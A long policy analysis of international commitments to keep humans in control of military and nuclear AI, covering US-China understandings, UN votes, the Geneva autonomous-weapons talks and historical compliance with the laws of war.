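When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls this an encouraging precedent but objects that the statement did not define how control should work in practice. The statement also omits the words "informing and executing", which appear in the American promise of 2022, so it covers less of the process.

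At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The channel does not limit what either side may build. It could help a government explain a mistake, such as the accidental sinkings in Deeks's first scenario, before the other side retaliates. The governments did not define an AI-related incident in their announcements, and each may hesitate to report one that reveals how a military system works.

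The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described it in three ways: people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI), SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

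These are different commitments. "Any military decisions" would cover the choice of a single target, while "major military actions" would exclude minor strikes but could include escalation during a war. "Launched" covers only the start of an operation. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so there is no official text to check these versions against.

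Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major or what involvement requires. If monitoring counts as involvement, all three versions allow AI to start an action while a person watches, an arrangement anticipated in the American targeting doctrine. The understanding would also not cover the unplanned clash of underwater vehicles that Deeks describes, which could start a war without anyone launching a major operation.

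If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, while the 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. Trump also accepted the understanding while opposing international regulation of AI, which suggests that he saw some American interest in keeping people involved.

### Withdrawing a promise and detecting a breach

| Declaration | Decisions covered | Main term left undefined | Who can drop it | How a breach might become known |
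|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear promise, 2022 | Starting and ending nuclear use | "Critical" actions | The president | A leak, or an inquiry after an accident |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out nuclear use | Positive human action | Congress, by a new law | Testimony or documents obtained by Congress |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Nuclear use | "Control and involvement" | Each government for itself | A leak, or an ally's knowledge |
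| Directive 3000.09 | Use of individual weapons | "Appropriate" judgment | The Pentagon or the president | Test records or accident reports |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Choosing and attacking targets | How closely people must monitor AI | The Pentagon | It foresees a change and makes no firm promise |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Mainly waging war | "Appropriate" oversight | Each endorsing state | A state's own disclosures |
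| Chinese and Russian statements on weapons | Waging war | How much control is enough | Each government | Study of captured weapons |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear use | "Human control" | Either leader | A leak or a defector |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Handling an incident | AI-related incident | Either government | An unanswered or misleading message |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Launching major operations | "Major" and "involved" | Either leader, without publishing anything | Probably intelligence, perhaps years later |

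Breaches of a commitment to human control are easiest to discover where the stakes are lowest. Engineers can take apart a captured drone and may be able to tell whether it needed an operator to attack, but they cannot inspect the software in a rival's command centre. If one country launches missiles, the other will see them on radar, but radar cannot show whether a general or a machine ordered the launch.

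*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, but states have yet to define which actions people must oversee. Some states may consider it enough to have a human on the loop, meaning someone who supervises the system and can intervene. Two governments could therefore make the same promise and build very different systems, each believing it had complied.

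### What a person in the loop can do

The best argument for these declarations is that somebody has to carry them out. A government that promises human control must decide which officer has the authority, what that officer sees and how the order reaches the weapon. Directive 3000.09 bans nothing, but it created a review process that engineers and commanders have to plan for. Koh thinks internal routines of this kind make states obey law, and this one could still operate in a crisis when no leader is thinking about the original promise. An officer under pressure to let a system fire by itself also has something official to cite when refusing.

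Declarations can also help rivals, because each side has less reason to fear a sudden launch by the other's machines if it knows that a person must approve a major attack. But after an accident, a government that trusts its rival's promise may conclude that a machine's mistaken attack was deliberate, because it assumes a person approved it. A channel for communicating about incidents is more useful if both sides admit that their safeguards can fail.

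The main objection is that a person can approve something without being able to check it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that the presence of a person is a poor measure of the risk of an accidental nuclear launch. It proposes that governments instead agree on a maximum probability of one, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Regulators of civil nuclear power use a similar method, tracing how one failure could lead to another and estimating the chance that every safeguard fails.

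Invented numbers show why they think this matters. Suppose that a warning system produces a convincing false report of an attack once in ten years. Other sensors fail to correct it in 1 case in 100, the officers on duty fail to catch it in 1 of 100 remaining cases, and a president who receives the warning orders a launch 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. Now suppose the officers come to trust the system and miss half of the false reports that reach them. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000. There is a human in the loop in both cases, and the government has kept its promise in both.

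Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier checks have failed. A president, for example, may be far more likely to believe a report because the officers have accepted it. Nobody has good data for these probabilities, and Saltini and Pan accept that reliable estimates may be impossible. A rival would also find the calculation hard to verify, which is a weakness Saltini and Pan identify in existing promises. The calculation would still be useful inside a government, because officials would have to ask how often the person catches an error.

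The European Leadership Network says that, at a minimum, human control would require decision-makers to know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee, because a missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and detection and consultation would use up part of that. The network therefore recommends taking nuclear forces off high alert, so that leaders do not have to respond immediately to a doubtful warning.

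Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Saltini and Pan add that people may distrust a sound system and hesitate when speed is critical. Experiments can measure both tendencies, but the declarations rarely specify how much checking a person must do.

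### When a rival can believe a promise

A government that breaks a promise of human control usually does so to gain speed. Let G be the value of that gain, A the penalty that others would impose if they found out, and d the chance that they would. A government that cares only about these consequences keeps its promise when

dA > G.

Suppose that A, the penalty if the government is discovered, is 10, and that the gain from removing the person in peacetime is 2. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 5, so the government keeps its word. With a 10 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 1, so it cheats. In a crisis in which a few seconds might save the state, the gain could rise to 12, and even certain discovery would not deter it. Verification can therefore prevent secret cheating in peacetime, but a government that thinks its survival depends on speed may accept the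 penalty.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They use "tying hands" to mean measures that increase the penalty for breaking a promise. A public statement ties a leader's hands if voters or foreign governments will punish the leader for going back on it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power over the country that broke it.

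Domestic law constrains a president more, because repealing it requires Congress and the debate alerts other countries. The Senate committee's draft would also help expose breaches by requiring weapons to record how they select targets and the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses. Yet the law works as a commitment only if the president obeys it. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power and has refused to follow some of its directions. If a president broke the law, Congress would have to respond by withholding money, investigating or impeaching. Rivals have even less reason to trust a Chinese law, because China's legislature does not act independently of the leadership.

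A government could also try to show that it is sincere by paying a cost in advance, such as scrapping an expensive autonomous system. But an insincere government may be willing to pay as much or more. Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to both, and the insincere government expects to gain another 20 by breaking its promise later. The sincere government would pay up to 5 to be believed, while the insincere one would pay up to 25. Patell and Guest therefore expect costs that only convey information to work poorly if the later gain from aggression is very large. Scrapping the system is more effective if the government cannot quickly rebuild it, because the government also loses the option of using it.

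Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make a forbidden act very difficult or impossible. For nuclear launch, one equivalent would be equipment that cannot fire until two officers turn physical keys, with no electronic way to bypass them. Inspectors could check a key more easily than millions of lines of software, but they would still need access to some of a country's most secret sites. Even with access, they could not tell whether the officers had any real chance to question the order.

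Governments may also abandon their promises. Patell and Guest point out that a country's intentions can change when its leaders do, or when the same leaders become more powerful. Trump rescinded the guidance containing Biden's 2024 nuclear prohibition less than two years after it was issued. A future American or Chinese leader could drop the Shenzhen understanding even more easily, perhaps without knowing exactly what it required.

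These obstacles are less serious if a rival is merely uncertain about American intentions. Patell and Guest argue that restraint only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. The same could be true of human control. A partial safeguard that a rival can see may lower the pressure to strike first, even if neither side fully trusts the other.

The remaining option is to reduce what a government gains by breaking its promise of human control. Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. A country with missile submarines that an enemy cannot find does not need a machine to answer a warning within seconds, so it loses little by waiting for a person to decide. Waiting is much riskier for a country that fears losing all its missiles in a first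 strike. If the United States used AI to track China's mobile launchers, it would therefore weaken China's reasons to keep a person in control, even if Washington kept its own promise.

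## How states vote when human control would become an obligation

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain and France had already promised much the same, but voted against the resolution. Votes and treaty talks test a state's commitment more than its own declarations do, because other governments help choose the wording and can later cite it against the state. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, but diplomats know they can lead to treaties and customary law.

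### The vote on nuclear command

In the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out systems that start, on their own, a decision to use nuclear weapons. It asked them to tell other governments how they apply those policies, voluntarily and as far as their security allowed.

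The result was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea, as well as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India, Pakistan and China abstained, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

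In a joint *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered by France, the three Western powers said the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their 2022 promise of human control. The complaint has some basis, because the only benefits the Assembly mentioned concern disarmament, such as better verification, and a nuclear power may care more about software that catches false alarms. But a government that disliked only the balance of the text could have abstained. Japan abstained, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

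The wording suggests that the three governments also wanted to avoid a broader commitment that other states could hold them to, though they did not say so. Their own promise covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions are critical. The resolution covers whole command, control and communications systems, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, where other states could ask what the nuclear powers had done about it. In the same statement, the three denied that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they have not joined, contributes in any way to customary law, so they were clearly aware that texts they had not accepted might one day be used against them.

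Russia's vote against is less surprising, since its nuclear doctrine does not specify what software may do. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists Russia among the five recognised nuclear powers that have affirmed human control in principle. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India, which had abstained, told an Assembly committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". That principle covers the final decision but not the warnings and analysis that lead up to it.

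Some supporters worried instead that a rule about controlling nuclear weapons might suggest the weapons were acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that its vote in favour was not "a license for any use or threat of use".

A year later, on 4 December 2026, all 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty made a similar demand, calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warning about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The parties have renounced nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by making the call.

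### Washington's objection to the UN

The United States changed its vote on military AI in general within a year. In 2024 it voted for a resolution encouraging states to address the opportunities and risks of AI in the military domain. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the resolution with only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States voted against a similar text, as did Israel and Burundi.

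| Subject of vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
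| Nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The 2025 resolution on military AI required very little. Its main practical step, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. The United States nevertheless said in its *Explanation of vote after the vote* that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the meeting could lead to a system of global control over a critical technology and over American forces, though it said it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change in the American position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

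Later American actions fit the stated reason. In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the membership of a civilian UN scientific panel on AI and lost by 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It did not attend the informal meeting on military AI that June. In the First Committee's debate in October, it argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

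Russia objects on other grounds. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, Russian diplomats at the June meeting accepted the idea of a permanent forum, provided that it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. They proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a decision and American objections had already prevented a formal session that year. China voted for the 2025 resolution and supports a new UN process, though Just Security expects China to be cautious about limits on its current military advantages.

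### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to a binding rule in talks on autonomous weapons held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Decisions in the talks require consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using that requirement to block treaty negotiations.

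In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text that characterises lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the text's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but said Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened it. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an article in Ukrainian that draws mainly on The Guardian. Both governments could accept human control as a general principle, but not a duty specifying what an officer must do before firing.

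In October the First Committee passed another resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour. The Red Cross, in a statement quoted by Anews, described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. If that is right, the resolution went further than the previous year's, in which the Assembly asked only for preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations", and support hardly fell.

At the convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign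 group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately stalled while the United States looked for wording everyone could accept. But the United States did not want to put human control into a binding treaty either, though it was willing to reach an unwritten understanding with its main rival. Its delegates pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, in the meeting that produced the Shenzhen understanding.

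Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding text, according to RBC-Ukraine. South Korea took this position even though it had sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI with the Netherlands. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a binding protocol or were prepared to. Ukraine's position is surprising because it was fighting for survival and relying heavily on drones, but any protocol was years away and Ukraine could have stayed out of it.

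Estimates of support for a treaty vary with the question. In 2025, Human Rights Watch counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating one. By September 2026, it counted only 76 that had backed moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but under a consensus rule they cannot open negotiations if any other party objects.

### Summits outside the UN

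The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, with meetings in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers invited companies and researchers as well as governments, but excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The United States, China, France and Britain endorsed the first summit's broad statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

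About 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul text, which included human control of nuclear decisions. In A Coruña only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and both the United States and China declined. None of these texts was binding, so fear of legal duties alone does not easily explain the fall in support. Just Security reports that the United States has also suspended work on the Political Declaration, which it launched outside the UN in 2023. This suggests that its objection to the UN does not fully explain its position. Kenya plans to host the fourth summit in the series in April 2027.

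### Why the decision to go to war is mostly missing

*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Software that advises a cabinet to invade a neighbour does not fit this description, because it does not engage a target. An automated defence system that struck back on its own probably would. A treaty based on this text could therefore limit some machines capable of starting a war, such as the underwater vehicles in Deeks's scenarios, without regulating AI advice that leads a government to start one.

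Part of the explanation is institutional. The convention restricts weapons, while the UN Charter governs the resort to force, so diplomats who wanted to discuss AI in cabinet decisions would have no obvious forum. The Red Cross, one of the most active supporters of a treaty, works on the conduct of war and avoids judging who was entitled to start it.

Rules for AI in decisions to go to war are also harder to write than rules for weapons, which have a manufacturer, a buyer and a moment when somebody switches them on. A decision to go to war can take months of secret argument, and software may have influenced only one intelligence estimate among hundreds. Few governments, even among those that would accept limits on drones, would let outsiders examine how that estimate reached the president.

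The resolutions on military AI are broader. In 2024 the committee mentioned the risks of miscalculation, escalation and "lowering the threshold for conflict", and asked for a report on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, but it set no duties. The nuclear resolution comes closest to a rule on a strategic decision, since a nuclear launch could begin a war or transform one. It doesn't cover conventional war or demand human control over a decision to refuse a ceasefire.

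### Whether existing law is enough

Some delegates in Geneva argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and a commander who uses a machine that cannot comply with them breaks existing law. A new treaty might also set definitions that technology soon makes obsolete, and states that obeyed it could be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

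The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but considers it too general. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), it asked for "more specific and practical regulations". *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that people who use these weapons will probably not know exactly whom or what they will strike, or when and where. An officer who switches on a drone for six hours has to judge proportionality before knowing whether it will find a tank in an empty field or one beside a school. The existing rule requires that judgment but doesn't limit how long the drone may fly, how large an area it may search or what it may attack. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

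Specific duties would help most where the general rule is open to dispute. A lawyer can tell far more easily whether a weapon is designed to attack people than whether its operator used appropriate judgment. But specific duties would also constrain armies more, and the major military powers have mostly resisted them.

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how much Russia and the United States matter. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that willing states should go ahead without the others. They could then avoid the consensus rule and write stronger terms, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Just Security considers a new UN process in which states could block decisions, which would reassure both countries enough to take part. That would probably produce a weaker text.

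### Whether anyone could check

Limits on AI are much harder to verify than limits on missiles. Inspectors can count missile silos and measure enriched uranium, but whether a drone waits for human approval may depend on a software setting. An army could show inspectors a compliant version of the software and install a different one after they leave.

Behaviour in battle would offer some evidence of whether people control attacks. If a country has 20 drone operators and each needs at least 10 seconds to check a target, together they can check no more than 120 attacks a minute. Observers who recorded 300 separate attacks in a minute could conclude that people had not checked them all. If they recorded 100, they would learn little, because the operators might have approved every attack without looking, or the drones might have acted alone. Jamming is another partial test. A drone that loses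 contact and then chooses a new target is acting alone, but one that continues towards its old target may have had a person's approval before the link failed.

A treaty could also require weapons to keep a tamper-resistant record of each approval for investigators to examine after a suspicious strike. This would work best between countries at peace. A government fighting for survival would be very unlikely to give its enemy records that reveal its tactics, and it could withhold or forge them. None of these methods would work for software that only advises leaders.

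These are serious reasons to doubt that a treaty would stop secret cheating, but weaker reasons to rely on existing law instead, because compliance with existing law is also hard to verify. No inspector can verify what civilian harm a commander expected before an airstrike, yet states accept proportionality as binding and sometimes prosecute people for violating it. A treaty without inspections could still shape training, purchasing and military manuals in countries that meant to keep it, though it would do less to reassure a rival.

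### Reading intent from a vote

Voting records are public and comparable across countries, but one vote can have several motives. Britain and France opposed the nuclear resolution but not the one on military AI, which suggests that their objection concerned nuclear policy. The United States opposed both, and it explained its votes with a mix of concern about the text and hostility to the UN. These votes do not show that any of the three governments planned to hand nuclear decisions to a machine.

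Invented numbers show how little an outsider should conclude. Suppose an analyst is 70 per cent confident that a nuclear-armed state intends to keep people in control. She thinks that such a state would refuse to support the resolution 8 times in 10, to protect its freedom of action, and that a state with the opposite intention would refuse 9 times in 10. After it refuses, her confidence should fall only slightly:

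(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

Votes in favour can be just as uninformative. None of the 118 supporters of the nuclear resolution has nuclear weapons, so none has a nuclear command system to keep under human control. Changes to a draft are better evidence because they show which words a government was willing to give up time and goodwill to remove. The deletion of the requirement to check targets before a strike indicates that the United States and Russia wanted to keep the option of attacking without that check, though they may never use it.

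A government may refuse to sign a treaty because it takes law seriously. If it expects to obey the treaty in wartime, it has to consider how compliance might put it at a disadvantage, a concern that doesn't arise for a government that plans to ignore the treaty. American reluctance could therefore mean either that officials expect their own lawyers to enforce the rule or that they expect to need fully autonomous weapons, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

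## What happened to earlier legal limits in hard times

Governments agreed to many limits on war before anyone proposed limits on AI, and some later fought wars in which obeying those limits could mean losing ships, soldiers or the war. Their conduct in those wars is therefore better evidence of whether limits hold than their votes are. Some limits survived years of total war, while others lasted a few hours. How much danger the state was in explains less of this difference than one might expect.

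### Two studies of the laws of war

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, and tested whether members of the Hague and Geneva Conventions killed fewer. They found no evidence that members did, even when the member was a democracy or when both sides had joined. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when their war aims were expansive. These results stayed the same when the researchers left out both world wars. Their explanation is that governments kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

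The political scientist James Morrow reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the draft of a later book, which covers wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Each case covers one side's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and his assistants searched histories and news reports, then graded the seriousness and frequency of violations. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance and 21 per cent low compliance. In the other 6 per cent, the side committed serious violations so often that it was effectively ignoring the rule.

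In Morrow's data too, a simple comparison shows hardly any difference between members and non-members. A difference appears once he allows for the issue, the type of government and the enemy's behaviour. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, the link between each side's conduct and the other's was 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more likely. When only one side had ratified, its conduct was better only if it was a democracy. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) had already reported much the same pattern, and the finished book, *Order within anarchy* (2014), also concludes that ratification by both sides strengthens compliance.

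The two studies differ partly because Valentino and colleagues looked only at the killing of civilians, which has the worst compliance record of any issue in Morrow's data. Any armed soldier can shoot a civilian, and civilians can seldom hit back. Chemical weapons, which soldiers can use only if commanders hand them out, have the best record.

Morrow found that ratification by both sides improved conduct most on issues where individual soldiers can easily break the rules, including the treatment of civilians, but Valentino and colleagues found no such improvement. Morrow's grades depend on judgment and, for a few obscure wars, on a single sentence in one source. Valentino and colleagues, in turn, may have missed a small effect. Treaties seem to have done little for civilians and more for people whose own army could retaliate in kind.

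Morrow found very few cases in which one side respected a rule while its enemy broke it frequently and seriously. Most of the sides that kept to the rule had little means of retaliating. A side that could have retaliated chose not to in only seven cases, all of which concerned wounded soldiers.

### Early breaches and late ones

Morrow predicted that states would break rules early in a war, because a state that can gain from breaking a rule loses part of the gain by waiting. He tested this by dating each side's first violation on each issue. The daily risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war, fell by more than half within a month, and was down to an eighth of its original level after a year. This differs from the common expectation that a government will abandon the rules as defeat approaches.

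Once one side had broken a rule, there was about a five-in-six chance that the other would do the same within five days. The data include dates but not motives, so some of these second violations may have happened even without the first.

Morrow found only nine cases in which the first serious breach by either side came after more than a year of war. The side that broke the rule was clearly losing in only one of them, when Serbia's retreating army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march across the Albanian mountains in 1915. Iraq was not close to defeat when it used mustard gas against Iran in 1983, although that looks more like the act of a desperate government. The fighting was still near the border.

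These dates count against the view, common to Acheson and many realists, that states break the law because they fear for their survival. The prospect of an advantage seems to have mattered more. But states that lost their wars and states in bloodier wars had somewhat worse records of compliance than others, so danger had some effect. A state facing destruction has also usually broken many of the rules already, which leaves few for testing whether that fear leads to violations.

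### States that would have complied anyway

Even a strong link between joining a treaty and following its rules would not prove that treaties restrain states, because states may join the treaties they already intend to obey. Suppose that a treaty has no effect, and that 60 of 100 states intend to obey its rule in any war while the other 40 do not. Fifty of the 60 join, and so do 10 of the other 40, for appearances. Then 50 of the 60 members comply (83 per cent), compared with 10 of the 40 non-members (25 per cent). The treaty caused none of this gap of 58 percentage points.

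The same problem can make a useful treaty look harmful. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* finds that treaties forbidding only the violent seizure of land are associated with more conflict. This is probably because neighbours who are already quarrelling sign them, though the treaties might instead provoke quarrels.

Morrow builds part of this problem into his explanation. He regards ratification as a signal that a state will comply if its enemy does. A treaty can then be useful even if it changes nobody's intentions, because each army knows what to expect from the other. He also compares wars in which both sides had ratified with wars in which only one had. This helps somewhat with the problem, because states usually join a treaty before they know whom they will fight. If a member's own intentions fully explained its conduct, it should treat all its enemies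 alike, whether or not they have ratified.

States that stay outside a treaty differ from its members in other ways. In the Second World War, Germany treated most British and American prisoners roughly as the 1929 Geneva Convention required, and only a few per cent of them died. More than half of its about 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died. The Soviet Union had not joined the convention, and German officials used this to justify how they treated Soviet prisoners. They also regarded Soviet soldiers as racial and political enemies, which probably explains far more of the difference.

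### The decline of conquest

The ban on conquest has a better record than the rules on how to fight. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, finds that changing borders by force became markedly less common over the preceding half-century. About 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 led to a transfer of land, compared with about 30 per cent afterwards. Governments still tried to take territory after 1945, and Zacher lists 40 attempts.

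Hathaway and Shapiro credit the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 with the decline in conquest. In Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, they put the average state's chance of suffering a conquest between 1816 and 1928 at 1.33 per cent a year, or about one conquest in a human lifetime. Since the Second World War, the chance has been 0.17 per cent a year, or roughly one conquest in six centuries. The average amount of land taken each year fell from 114,088 square miles to 5,772.

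These figures show that conquest declined but not that the pact caused the decline. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, published in Humanity, that Hathaway and Shapiro's choice of periods hides an earlier decline. Between March 1921 and April 1928, states took only about 1,100 square miles by force worldwide. Mulder partly credits the League of Nations and partly trade, which had made informal influence more attractive than ruling conquered land. The great powers had little to lose by outlawing conquest in 1928, because they had already acquired their empires. Brazeal, in a review of Hathaway and Shapiro's book, also sees no turning point in their data in 1928.

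The pact also failed to prevent the Second World War, even though, as a review on Lawfare points out, every major belligerent had joined it. Hathaway and Shapiro count it in the pact's favour that the victors later reversed most of the conquests by Germany, Italy and Japan, but those reversals required the military defeat of all three countries.

Since 1945, nuclear weapons, American alliances and the lower profits of holding land have discouraged conquest alongside the law, and their effects are hard to separate statistically. The law does appear to have changed how states take territory. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, notes that peace treaties and declarations of war have become rare along with conquest. States that still use force increasingly present others with a *fait accompli*, which other governments often refuse to recognise as legal.

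### Neutrality in 1914

Germany's invasion of Belgium in August 1914 is the classic case of a state breaking a treaty out of necessity. Prussia had joined the other great powers in guaranteeing Belgian neutrality in 1839. But the German army's only plan for a two-front war was to march through Belgium, defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg admitted the breach in parliament and complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over a "scrap of paper".

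Germany had partly created the necessity itself, since its generals had chosen the plan years earlier and prepared no real alternative. They had also decided to leave the neutral Netherlands alone, because Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could keep trading if the war lasted. Germany did what its planners thought useful both when it broke one country's neutrality and when it respected another's.

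Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality helped bring Britain into the war. Many British ministers had opposed joining a war between France and Germany, but the invasion of Belgium persuaded most of them. German planners had discounted the risk of British entry because they expected to win before Britain's small army could matter. In repeated-game terms, they put little weight on later rounds.

In the same weeks, colonial officials also tried to keep central Africa neutral. The Berlin Act of 1885 gave the colonial powers the option of keeping much of the region out of a European war. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) describes how Belgium, already under German attack at home, ordered its forces in the Congo not to attack the neighbouring German colonies. A newspaper for British settlers in Kenya called for neutrality as well. The settlers were few and feared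 that a war among Europeans would encourage Africans to rebel.

The plan failed, mainly because London opposed it. According to Goettlich, European empires had taken no established colonial territory from one another between 1815 and 1914. That restraint lasted while it suited every government concerned, and ended within weeks once an important government saw more advantage in fighting.

### Explaining a breach away

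Bethmann Hollweg's admission was unusual. Governments that break a rule more often claim that it does not cover what they did, and Germany soon made this kind of claim about Belgium. In the autumn of 1914 it published captured records of talks between British and Belgian officers and argued that Belgium had already given up its neutrality.

The next spring, German troops released chlorine gas at Ypres. Germany had agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. It argued that it had kept this promise because the gas came from cylinders on the ground. Its enemies responded with gas too, and soon both sides were firing it in shells, which the agreement plainly prohibited.

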